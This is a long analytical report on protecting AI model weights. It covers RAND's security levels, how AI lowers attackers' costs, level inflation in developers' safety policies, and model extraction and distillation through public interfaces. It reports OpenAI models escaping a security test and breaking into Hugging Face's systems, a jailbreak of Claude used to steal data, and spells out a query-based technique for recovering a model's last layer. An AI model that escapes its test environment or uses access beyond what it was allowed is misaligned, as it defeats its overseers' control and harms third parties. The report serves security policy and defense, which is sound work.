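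If SL3 requires defenses against both outsiders and insiders, the grade still doesn't show when a company has only one of the two. RAND could fix this by splitting SL3 in two, without changing the rest of its scale. A developer could then report that it meets the level for outsiders but not yet for insiders. The scale would be slightly less simple, but officials would know which defenses were missing.

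### Attacks that almost anyone can carry out

The ranking matters less if weak attackers can use the same routes as strong ones. Experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked about the theft of unpublished AI techniques judged several routes feasible even for OC1 attackers, who are amateurs with $1,000. These routes included exposed credentials, wrongly configured systems, social engineering, former employees and compromised software suppliers. Such attacks need little technical sophistication and succeed mainly because of human error and flawed processes on the defender's side.

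The finding only partly applies to weights. A former employee can remember a training technique but not a terabyte of numbers. But exposed passwords and badly configured servers can help a thief steal either. In its 2024 scores, RAND already rated social engineering as feasible for amateurs attacking a company with basic defenses.

Attackers of this kind have breached large companies. In July 2020 a 17-year-old in Florida and a few accomplices deceived Twitter employees over the phone and took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Elon Musk. RAND's list of breaches includes the 2022 theft of Microsoft source code by Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers.

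In the most recent example, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security company in India, used rival Anthropic's model Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They said it took less than 72 hours (CBS News, *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*, 2026). They reached several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and, through them, some of the company's software. *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that the team worked under OpenAI's program that rewards people for finding flaws. OpenAI paid $6,500 and said it had fixed the problems.

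None of these cases refutes RAND's ranking, which implies that stronger attackers can do whatever weaker ones can. A foreign intelligence service could presumably also have fooled Twitter's employees. A counterexample would be a weaker attacker who succeeded where a stronger one had tried and failed against the same defenses. Such cases would most likely involve insiders, but people outside the targeted organization would rarely hear about the failed attempt.

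The victims were probably less secure than their size suggested. New York's financial regulator found that Twitter had gone seven months without a chief information security officer before the attack. A company can be large and spend heavily but still fall below SL2 because of basic mistakes.

But if a successful attack by amateurs always proves that the victim was below SL2, no breach could ever show that the SL2 measures are inadequate. To test the measures, someone would have to grade the company before an attack. The closest thing to a grade for OpenAI is Thiergart's personal estimate in 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2. Three people working for 72 hours put in at most nine days of work between them, less than the several weeks RAND allows a lone OC2 hacker. If that estimate was right for OpenAI, the break-in is some evidence that the SL2 measures are too weak.

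It is weak evidence. A level means only that most attacks of a given class will probably fail, and the public rarely hears about the failures. OpenAI's rewards program also removed the risk of prosecution, which RAND includes when it scores an attack's difficulty. An attacker with access to an employee account would still need to get from there to the weights.

These breaches do show why RAND makes its levels cumulative. A state can use any route that an amateur can, and then it doesn't need its expensive tools. For a company that an amateur can breach, RAND's ordering of the attackers above OC1 hardly matters.

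### What $1,000 buys with AI

RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, and its definition of OC1, an amateur with a $1,000 budget, doesn't specify whether that budget can be spent on AI. If it can, OC1 attackers become more dangerous every time models improve, and SL1 becomes harder to reach. If it can't, a hobbyist with a good AI model belongs in OC2 or higher. Either way, a company that doesn't improve its security can stop fewer hobbyists than before.

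RAND's own researchers have measured part of the change. They first gave people chatbots from August 2025 and up to eight hours to complete a set of hacking exercises. Novices and technically skilled users alike almost never solved the harder exercises, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model work on a computer by itself. Using models available in April 2026, it solved each exercise in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

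Those exercises had fixed solutions and nobody defending the target. One model also used progress left behind by another model, which saved it time and money. Still, the comparison is close to the one needed for RAND's scale, because it holds the task fixed and changes only the help an unskilled person can buy.

Tests on larger targets show the same trend. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and measures whether models can break into them without human help. In April 2026 it reported the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest network in every completed run. That network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed on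 it every time. AISI said the speed of progress had surprised it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

The result most relevant to RAND's classes is the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that price, an OC1 budget would pay for about 20 attempts. But AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. An amateur using the public version against a real company would have none of these advantages.

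Safeguards are a weaker obstacle where anyone can download a model and run it without the developer's controls. On AISI's earlier network test, such open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. It also gives AISI's cost for a test run of 100 million tokens:

| Model | Cost of one run | Runs for $1,000 |
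|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed) | About $85 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | About $46 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 | 840 |

A cheaper run may be a worse one, so the last column measures opportunities to attack, not success. It still exposes a problem with RAND's scores. Each score describes a single operation, but AI lets an attacker repeat the attack many times within one operation. If each run had a 10 percent chance of success and the runs were independent, 21 runs would have an 89 percent chance of at least one success. An attack that deserved RAND's lowest score when a person had to carry it out by hand could then deserve the highest. Runs of the same model probably tend to fail in the same way, so the real gain is smaller. A company with good monitoring might also notice the first few attempts.

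### Attacks outside the laboratory

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a security test and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an attack would typically take a skilled human a couple of weeks, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Star's *OpenAI models pulled off hack in hours that usually takes weeks* (2026). Hugging Face later counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about five a minute. The models also used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*.

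RAND defines its classes by people, weeks and dollars, which describe this attack poorly, but it also includes operations "comparable to" the human ones it describes. Although no hacker carried out this attack, it would take one skilled person a couple of weeks, which makes it roughly an OC2 operation by that standard. The exposed credentials are also the kind of mistake that the experts thought even an amateur could exploit.

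Evidence about criminals is weaker. VPNCentral's *Hacker Jailbreaks Claude AI to Generate Exploits and Steal Mexican Government Data* describes a single attacker who used Claude to take 150 gigabytes from Mexican agencies that had outdated software and weak logins. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but the state of Jalisco, one of the supposed victims, denies that a breach took place.

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organizations signed an open letter on cyberattacks (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicts that attacks using AI will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months. Many signatories sell AI or security services, so they have an interest in the spending they recommend. But the weaknesses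 they list, including misconfigured systems, outdated software and weak logins, are much the same ones that let attackers of modest ability into large companies before AI could help them.

### Skill gets cheaper, but access doesn't

AI doesn't raise every class equally. The security company Irregular tested two OpenAI models on real software and hardware, with tasks at four levels of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

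| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

If this pattern holds, AI is narrowing the gap between amateurs and professionals faster than the gap between professionals and the best state hackers. The classes would stay in the same order, but the lower ones would be closer together. However, the two scores of zero at the top level don't show how close the newer model came to succeeding, and states can use the same models with far more computing power and their own secret tools.

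AI also supplies only some of the resources that distinguish attackers. It can give a hobbyist hacking skill, but not an employee's badge, a state's legal protection or a team of burglars. The person who gains most may therefore be the disgruntled researcher, who already has access and mainly lacks skill. With a capable model, that researcher may be at least as good a hacker as the lone professional, and still has a company login. Combining defenses against unskilled insiders with defenses against skilled outsiders may not be enough to stop a skilled insider.

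Defenders can use the same tools. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to search a test version of its own research platform for misconfigurations. It found and fixed several problems, including a previously unnoticed one that let attackers impersonate other users. A company that searches its systems this way could close many of the routes open to amateurs. To stay ahead of attackers, it would have to repair flaws quickly, because an attacker needs only one that is still open.

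Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations." The agency considers a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, but its advice has not changed and it mainly wants organizations to act faster.

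RAND's scores date from 2024, and updating them to account for attackers' use of AI would change the benchmarks. If AI raises an amateur's chance of succeeding with an attack vector from 10 to 30 percent, the defense against that vector moves down to SL1. If a lone hacker can now find zero-days with a rented model, the second independent layer of security belongs at SL2 instead of SL3.

In 2024, RAND marked seven attack vectors as open to rapid change. Five were specific to AI, so at most two were among the 15 vectors for ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords. The tests and break-ins of 2026 show the most change in those 15, which also need new scores most urgently.

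## Whether a level keeps its meaning once companies and regulators use it

A level can lose its meaning even if attackers stay the same. Once a company can win customers, permits or praise by reporting SL3, it has a reason to look for the easiest way to do so. Critics fear this will lead to box-ticking and level inflation.

Box-ticking means installing the listed measures without getting the security they were meant to provide. For example, a company can buy software that enforces SL3's two-person rule for sensitive code, but if its engineers approve each other's changes without reading them, one dishonest engineer can still plant a flaw.

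Level inflation means claiming a security level after loosening its requirements. A company might decide that "insider threats" includes cleaners and receptionists but not engineers, then report SL3 because it can stop a dishonest cleaner. Every measure it reports may be real, but its "SL3" would mean weaker protection than RAND's SL3.

Each of RAND's levels has a goal and a benchmark, and a company that cites a level may treat the benchmark as a checklist or reinterpret the goal. RAND said that its lists were not a compliance regime, but it also offered the levels as "a rough blueprint" for the safety policies in which companies promise stricter security for more dangerous models. Once a company has made such a promise, people will use the levels to check whether the company has kept it.

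### What a nearly complete list means

RAND's overview of the SL3 benchmark lists about 40 measures beyond those of the lower levels. A company with 36 of them could say that it is 90 percent of the way to SL3, whichever four it lacks. One such company might lack decoy systems to lure intruders, a register of known risks, an inventory of its software and a program for reporting suspicious behavior. Another might lack an insider threat program, an interface that stops staff from copying the weights, rules on who must approve sensitive actions, and a second independent layer of security.

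Most security engineers would probably worry more about the second company, but they couldn't use RAND's list to show how much worse its security is. RAND's experts agreed more on which measures belonged in a benchmark than on which ones contribute most to security, so the list has no weights. A company that has every measure on the list has the important ones, whichever they are, but if it has only some of them, you can't tell much from the list about how secure it is.

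The experts did agree overwhelmingly on two priorities. One was modern, well-implemented security infrastructure, which lets a security team control and monitor everything else. An auditor can easily confirm that a company has this infrastructure, but judging whether the company runs it well is much harder. The other was confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it. RAND considered it not yet ready for production in 2024 and included it in the SL4 list only "when available." A company could therefore argue that it had completed the SL4 list without one of the experts' top two priorities.

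Companies can also have measures from a high level while struggling with basic ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading developers at a level "broadly equivalent" to SL3 but doesn't name a test. It notes that Anthropic already had one SL4 measure, which allows only approved programs to run, and part of another. Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems, but enforced the limit through the network instead of the hardware that SL4 requires.

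The same commentary describes several lapses at Anthropic. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview, a model the company hadn't yet announced. In April a group of unauthorized users reached the model through a contractor's access. Neither incident involved a theft of weights. RAND's SL2 list includes training on configuration errors and a review of suppliers' security. The lapses don't prove that Anthropic lacked either measure, since trained people still make mistakes, but a count of completed measures would have given little warning of them.

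### How companies restate the levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security "at a level generally aligned with" RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do. The company specifies that it means the levels' goals and principles, not their benchmarks.

This choice is reasonable because RAND expected to correct its lists, and a company that designs its own chips and data centers may find better ways to stop the same attackers. The wording also gives DeepMind no reason to tick boxes, since it gets no credit for completing a list it hasn't adopted.

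DeepMind's phrase "generally aligned" leaves outsiders with little to check. RAND's SL3 goal already contains the word "likely," and "generally aligned" adds a second approximation. DeepMind could reply that it had never adopted the SL3 list if it lacked half the measures on it, or that most such attempts would have failed if a criminal group stole a model. DeepMind also presents the levels as recommendations for the whole industry and says that its own adoption may depend on what other developers do.

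OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes a "High" security standard through general themes and doesn't specify which attackers it should stop. As a result, nobody can tell which RAND level the standard resembles or accuse OpenAI of lowering its goal.

Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The ASL-3 standard combines safeguards against misuse with protection for model weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing for the standard before any of its models required it, and first applied it to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

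The names "ASL-3" and "SL3" are easy to confuse, but they promise different things. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." The policy then lists which attackers count:

| Attacker | RAND's SL3 goal | Anthropic's ASL-3 from May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organized criminals, terrorists and corporate spies | Included | Included |
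| Employees without access to systems that process the weights | Included | Included |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | Included | Excluded |
| State programs using broad, untargeted techniques | Depends on the operation's resources | Included |
| State programs that target the company with new methods | Left to SL4 and SL5 | Excluded |

The policy also excludes about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. The biggest difference from SL3, in the third row, results from a late change. Before May 14, 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," people who were both highly sophisticated and under a state's influence. Since then, the policy has excluded insiders who meet either condition. It defines sophistication by access, not skill, so an engineer who can't hack but can request access to the right systems counts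 as a sophisticated insider.

Anthropic called this "a minor revision" to a footnote. The change is short, but it excludes from the standard the employees who could most easily take the weights. Anthropic made it in the same month it put the standard into effect. Critics suspected that the company revised it because it had to meet ASL-3 and couldn't meet the older version. The timing fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it, because a company preparing to apply a standard for the first time would also look closely at ambiguous wording.

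The exclusion also makes the rest of the standard harder to believe. The standard still covers criminal groups, which can take over an engineer's laptop. If Anthropic can stop criminals who use an engineer's login, it should also be able to stop many dishonest engineers, and wouldn't need such a broad exclusion. If it can't, its protection against criminals is weaker than the policy suggests. Readers have also disagreed about whether "insiders" includes the staff and executives of the companies that run Anthropic's data centers.

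Anthropic changed its approach again in 2026, arguing that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. The main chapters of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) cover recommendations for the industry, a roadmap and regular risk reports, and the ASLs appear only in an appendix of notes. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps this arrangement.

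This reduces the danger of inflation, because a company that relies less on a label has less reason to apply it loosely. A prose report can also describe weaknesses that a single number doesn't show. But a report has no fixed threshold that the company can fail to meet. Under the older policy, outsiders could at least ask whether Anthropic had met ASL-3 before releasing a model.

### Twelve safety policies compared

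Vague wording is common in such policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. Most of the companies could improve a great deal by using existing practices, since a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

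The scores cover far more than security, and they measure what companies promise in writing rather than how well those companies protect their models. A company with excellent security and a vague policy would score badly. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 revisions. Its findings about wording are more relevant to security levels than its total scores are.

Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Some had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a sensible correction or a weakened commitment unless the company publishes a changelog that gives reasons. By that standard, Anthropic handled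 its May 2025 revision better than a company that changes its policy silently, because it announced the new exclusion and added a changelog.

Few companies have anyone inside who could object to a generous reading of the company's rules. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors. If each company thinks it is safe enough because its rivals are no safer, all of them can lower their standards together.

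Regulation could strengthen the incentive to make vague commitments. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator can test a promise to stop "cybercrime syndicates and insiders" more easily than a promise of "appropriate" security, so a company that makes the vaguer promise faces much less risk of a fine. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by specifying what a framework must contain, including the attackers it covers.

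### The ratings of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how well the two developers protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3."

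Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the reviews and said RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. Reuters couldn't verify the report and got no immediate reply from either company.

If Anthropic is right about access, the rating is an informed estimate. An outsider can learn about a company's security from job advertisements, published policies, past incidents and conversations with staff, but would find it much harder to learn how many people can copy the weights, or whether one layer of security would hold after another had failed. A company that uses decoys well will keep them secret. RAND's own SL3 list includes a far more thorough examination, by a well-funded team of elite outsiders with access to the system's design and code.

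The phrase "at or just below" adds to the uncertainty. Some of RAND's experts wanted the SL3 benchmark slightly higher, some wanted it slightly lower, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. Two competent reviewers could therefore find the same facts at a company and disagree about whether it had reached SL3. Whether it has matters because SL2 doesn't cover insiders.

The conclusion about states is better supported. SL3 doesn't aim to stop the operations of leading intelligence agencies, so the companies would be vulnerable to them on either reading. Anthropic similarly wrote in an August 2026 risk report that its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 wasn't good enough, that sophisticated insiders and states using new chains of zero-days were "out of scope," and that no leading developer could stop such attackers. This counts against the idea that Anthropic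 was inflating its level, because the company volunteered the weakness before the newspaper reported it.

The rating changed as other outlets repeated it. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, put the companies "below" level 3 in the summary and "at or below" it in the text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) kept the original wording, as did the Israeli news site ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). Each account also contains a detail that affects how readers would understand the level:

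| Account | Rating given | Other detail |
|---|---|---|
| Faisal | At or just below level 3 | Describes the scale as covering "theft, tampering or exploitation" |
| Mehta | "Below" in the summary, "at or below" in the text | Calls level 3 the "required" standard |
| EconoTimes | At or just below level 3 | Points out that the rating applies to the companies, not to their models |
| ynet | Level 3 or slightly below | Describes the reviews as carried out at the two companies |

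Some of these details are wrong or doubtful. RAND's security levels for model weights cover tampering only as a step toward theft, so Faisal's readers might assume that a level 3 company has protection that nobody assessed. Mehta uses the word "required", but RAND only describes level 3 and doesn't require any company to reach it. ynet's wording suggests that reviewers worked inside the companies, which Anthropic denies.

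EconoTimes points to a weakness in the rating itself. RAND defines a level for a system, and a company may protect an unreleased model much better than one it runs on a customer's premises. A single grade for the whole company could describe the least-protected copy of any important model, the best-protected copy or some kind of average, and each meaning would call for a different response.

Both Faisal and Mehta describe SL3 as enough to stop criminals and other attackers without state support, but neither mentions that it also requires protection against insiders. Anthropic's August report excluded sophisticated insiders, so the company might stop nearly every criminal group and still fall short of SL3 because of its own staff. A reader of the news accounts would more likely conclude that its defenses against hackers were slightly too weak.

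None of the four accounts names a test. The estimate in *Closing the AI Security Gap* and Thiergart's from 2025 put the industry at roughly the same level. Three similar estimates are stronger evidence than one, but all of them may depend on the same few conversations and published reports.

### What defense contractors reported about themselves

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser and one of the experts RAND thanked in 2024, told the *Financial Times* that AI companies should "be required to do a lot more." The US Defense Department already requires contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information to follow NIST SP 800-171, a standard with 110 security requirements. Since late 2020, many have also had to assess their own compliance and report a score.

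The scoring system gives each measure a weight, which RAND's lists don't. A contractor starts at 110 and subtracts one, three or five points for each requirement it hasn't met, depending on how important the department considers that requirement. The lowest possible score is −203. Two contractors that each miss five requirements could score 105 and 85, so an official can see which has the more serious gaps. The weights are still a matter of judgment, and RAND's experts might not have agreed on them.

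Weights don't help if the contractor reports the wrong score. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. According to the US Justice Department, an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its actual score was −142, which is 246 points lower on a scale that spans 313. MORSECORP didn't correct the figure until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it, and it paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

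This case shows how far a contractor's self-assessment can be from an outsider's, even with detailed requirements, a published scoring method and penalties for false claims. RAND's benchmarks have no scoring method, and an AI company that overstates its level may face no penalty. One case doesn't show how often contractors overstate their security, since prosecutors are likely to pursue the worst cases.

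The Defense Department has been moving to outside checks through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which began to appear in contracts in November 2025. At its lowest level, contractors still assess themselves. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, and many contracts at this level require contractors to be assessed by an accredited outside organization. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, which government assessors check.

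This record is relevant to RAND's scale because the SL3 benchmark includes the measures in SP 800-171 and, in future, those in CMMC Level 3. But RAND asks companies to implement the measures, not to obtain the certificate. An AI company could therefore complete this part of the SL3 list by vouching for its own compliance, an arrangement the Defense Department is moving away from.

The comparison has limits. The department has many thousands of suppliers, including small workshops with no security staff, while only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. These companies can afford specialists, and a government could examine each far more closely than it could every maker of aircraft parts. The record doesn't show that AI companies exaggerate their security, and Anthropic's August report is evidence of the opposite in at least one case. The record also can't show that certification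 would stop a theft, because a contractor can meet every requirement a CMMC assessor checks and still lose files to a capable state.

### Goals, lists and outside tests

Defining a level by a goal is the best protection against box-ticking. A company with every listed measure hasn't reached SL3 if a crime syndicate could still easily steal the weights. The goal also requires companies to do more as attackers improve. A company that installed every SL3 measure in 2024 may not be able to stop a criminal group that uses a 2026 model, but the list alone wouldn't require it to add anything.

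Outsiders can't see whether a company meets a level's goal, and the company has every reason to be optimistic. A fixed list of required measures limits that optimism because a measure such as an insider threat program either exists or doesn't, and a company that drops one after a year must explain why. The list should rarely use phrases such as "when available" and "best effort", which are easier to interpret loosely than a numerical limit such as a maximum rate for outgoing data. Someone also has to revise the list, and each revision needs a date so that nobody compares a company on the 2024 list with one on a stricter later version.

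A company that reports both its security goals and its departures from the benchmark measures is easier to trust than one that reports only one of these. DeepMind, for example, could keep its commitment to RAND's goals and also publish which benchmark measures it doesn't use and what it does instead. Publishing these details would give attackers some information, so the company might share them only with a regulator or an outside reviewer. It could still publish the number of departures and the reviewer's opinion of them.

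Outside testing helps with both problems. If a tester gets past the two-person approval rule, the company has adopted the rule without making it effective. A tester can also work from RAND's definition instead of the company's. RAND's lists include such testing from SL2 upward, requiring companies to have external reviews and to reward people who report flaws. CBS News reported a break-in at OpenAI by Hacktron's researchers, who were working under such a rewards program. A review of OpenAI's paperwork would not have found the flaws they used.

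But a test can have the same weaknesses as the level it checks. If a company hires testers to check its security against ASL-3, and the standard doesn't cover threats from engineers with access to the weights, the testers may never try what such an engineer could do. They would then find no failure, and the company could truthfully report that it had passed. RAND's SL3 list guards against this by requiring tests of insider threats.

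Testing can also become a formality. RAND's overview describes who should attack the system and what access they should have, but it sets no result the company must achieve. A company could hire an excellent team, lose its weights in the exercise, and still have the measure "advanced red-teaming" in place. Officials who rely on a level should ask what the testers tried, whether they got the weights, and whether the company fixed the problem before it claimed the level.

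A company that chooses and pays its testers can also choose lenient ones. Anthropic's 2026 policy has rules on how the company selects outside reviewers for its risk reports and what access they get. A regulator could go further and appoint the testers itself. This seems feasible for SL3, because skilled private teams can imitate criminals and dishonest employees reasonably well. For SL4 and SL5, the government would probably also have to supply the attackers, as Nevo proposes.

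## How much of a model can be taken through its public interface

A thief who can't reach the weight file can still open an account and query the model. Every answer depends on the weights and so reveals a little about them. Attackers can use the answers to work out the numbers in the file, which is called model extraction, or to train a second model to answer as the first one does, which is called distillation.

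Writers often confuse distillation with model extraction. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes distillation attacks as "also known as model extraction attacks." A provider can hinder extraction by hiding or blurring the precise technical details it requires, but distillation needs only the ordinary text that customers pay for.

### One layer for a few dollars

In the best known extraction from a commercial language model, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used only paid queries to recover the last layer of OpenAI models then on sale (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

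The attack exploits the way a language model picks its next token. The model first condenses the text so far into a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer, a large table of weights, turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which for GPT-4 has about 100,000 entries. A standard formula, softmax, then converts the scores into probabilities. If g(p) is the hidden state after a prompt p and W is the last layer, then:

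probabilities = softmax(W · g(p))

All 100,000 scores are computed from the few thousand numbers in the hidden state, so they can't vary independently. If the hidden state held just two numbers, anyone who had seen the scores for two different prompts could write every later set of scores as a mixture of those two. With 2,048 numbers, they would need 2,048 sets. An attacker can therefore find the size of the hidden state by sending random prompts and counting how many of the resulting sets are independent. On Pythia-1.4B, a public model whose hidden state has 2,048 numbers, the count stopped rising at 2,048.

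An attacker can also apply a matrix technique called singular value decomposition to the same scores to get the layer's weight matrix, W, multiplied by an unknown square matrix. The result is the same layer expressed in different coordinates. Carlini and colleagues proved that an attacker who sees only the scores can't recover W exactly from a transformer of the usual design.

The team knew of no provider that gave customers the full set of scores. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the top five tokens, but it also let customers add a bonus to the score of any token they chose. The team gave four tokens at a time a large bonus, which pushed them into the top five beside a reference token, and then subtracted the bonus. Collecting one full set of scores this way takes 25,000 queries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

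| OpenAI model | Size of hidden state | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission in advance. It confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. After the team's warning, both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack is about ten times cheaper when a customer can add a bonus and see probabilities in the same query, so one possible defense is to forbid that combination. Removing the bonus would be safer, but customers have legitimate uses for it, such as restricting what a model may write.

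The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, a public model from Meta, it has about 262 million weights (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4 percent of the total, which is not enough to run the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers beneath, because the model's calculations there are not linear. Earlier methods that recovered every weight worked only on small, simple networks. But the size of the hidden state gives a rough indication of the size of the whole model, which companies often keep secret.

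RAND's experts held views on extracting a model through its public interface that ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. RAND cites an older case in which attackers worked out a mobile phone's secret key by repeatedly querying the algorithm that used it, although the algorithm's designers had tried to prevent this. But that key had only 128 bits, while a one-terabyte model has 8 trillion.

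### Training an imitation

Distillation avoids this problem because the imitator never needs the original model's weights. The imitator starts with its own model, often one that anyone can download. It sends the target thousands or millions of questions, saves the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to produce the rest. If the target shows its reasoning, the imitator can train on the steps as well as the answers.

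Developers openly distill their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and gives the example of laboratories that make smaller, cheaper versions of their models for customers.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) provides one of the clearest measurements from such a case. It describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek also trained a model the same size as one of these without R1's answers, using large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practices problems and is rewarded for correct solutions. The table compares the scores on a mathematics contest, a set of graduate-level science questions and a programming test.

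| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the original | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| 32-billion-parameter model trained by practice alone | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

The imitation scored within about 7 to 9 points of R1 on each test, although R1 is larger, with 671 billion parameters. It also beat the model that had learned by practice, by a wide margin in mathematics and programming. A much smaller imitation, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9 percent in mathematics, so the result depends heavily on the model being trained.

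A small number of a model's answers can be enough to improve another model substantially. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. Its score on a mathematics contest rose from 8 of 30 problems to 15, and to 17 when the team made it think for longer. Training on all 59,000 examples they had collected gave 16. The Qwen model had probably learned most of the mathematics already, and the examples taught it to reason at length before answering, so a weaker starting model would have gained less.

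Other abilities transfer poorly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged the imitations about as good as ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed little or no progress on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. The imitations had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without its factual knowledge. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by later standards, but the finding still explains why an imitator needs to choose questions that cover the skills it wants to copy.

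Someone who trains a model on another model's outputs can leave out every refusal, so the copy need not inherit the original's safeguards. The training data still won't contain the answers that the original refused to give, but the copy may have enough general ability to work some of them out, and its owner can train it further without the original developer's consent.

### The campaigns of 2026

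In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which many honest customers would exceed. According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks that month, and Google said one involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

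In June 2026, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from Claude (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). By September, the company had counted five campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges, and it attributed 151 million of those to Alibaba (Begeek, *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude*, 2026). The September figure for Alibaba may include the one from June, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. Part of the increase may also reflect better detection.

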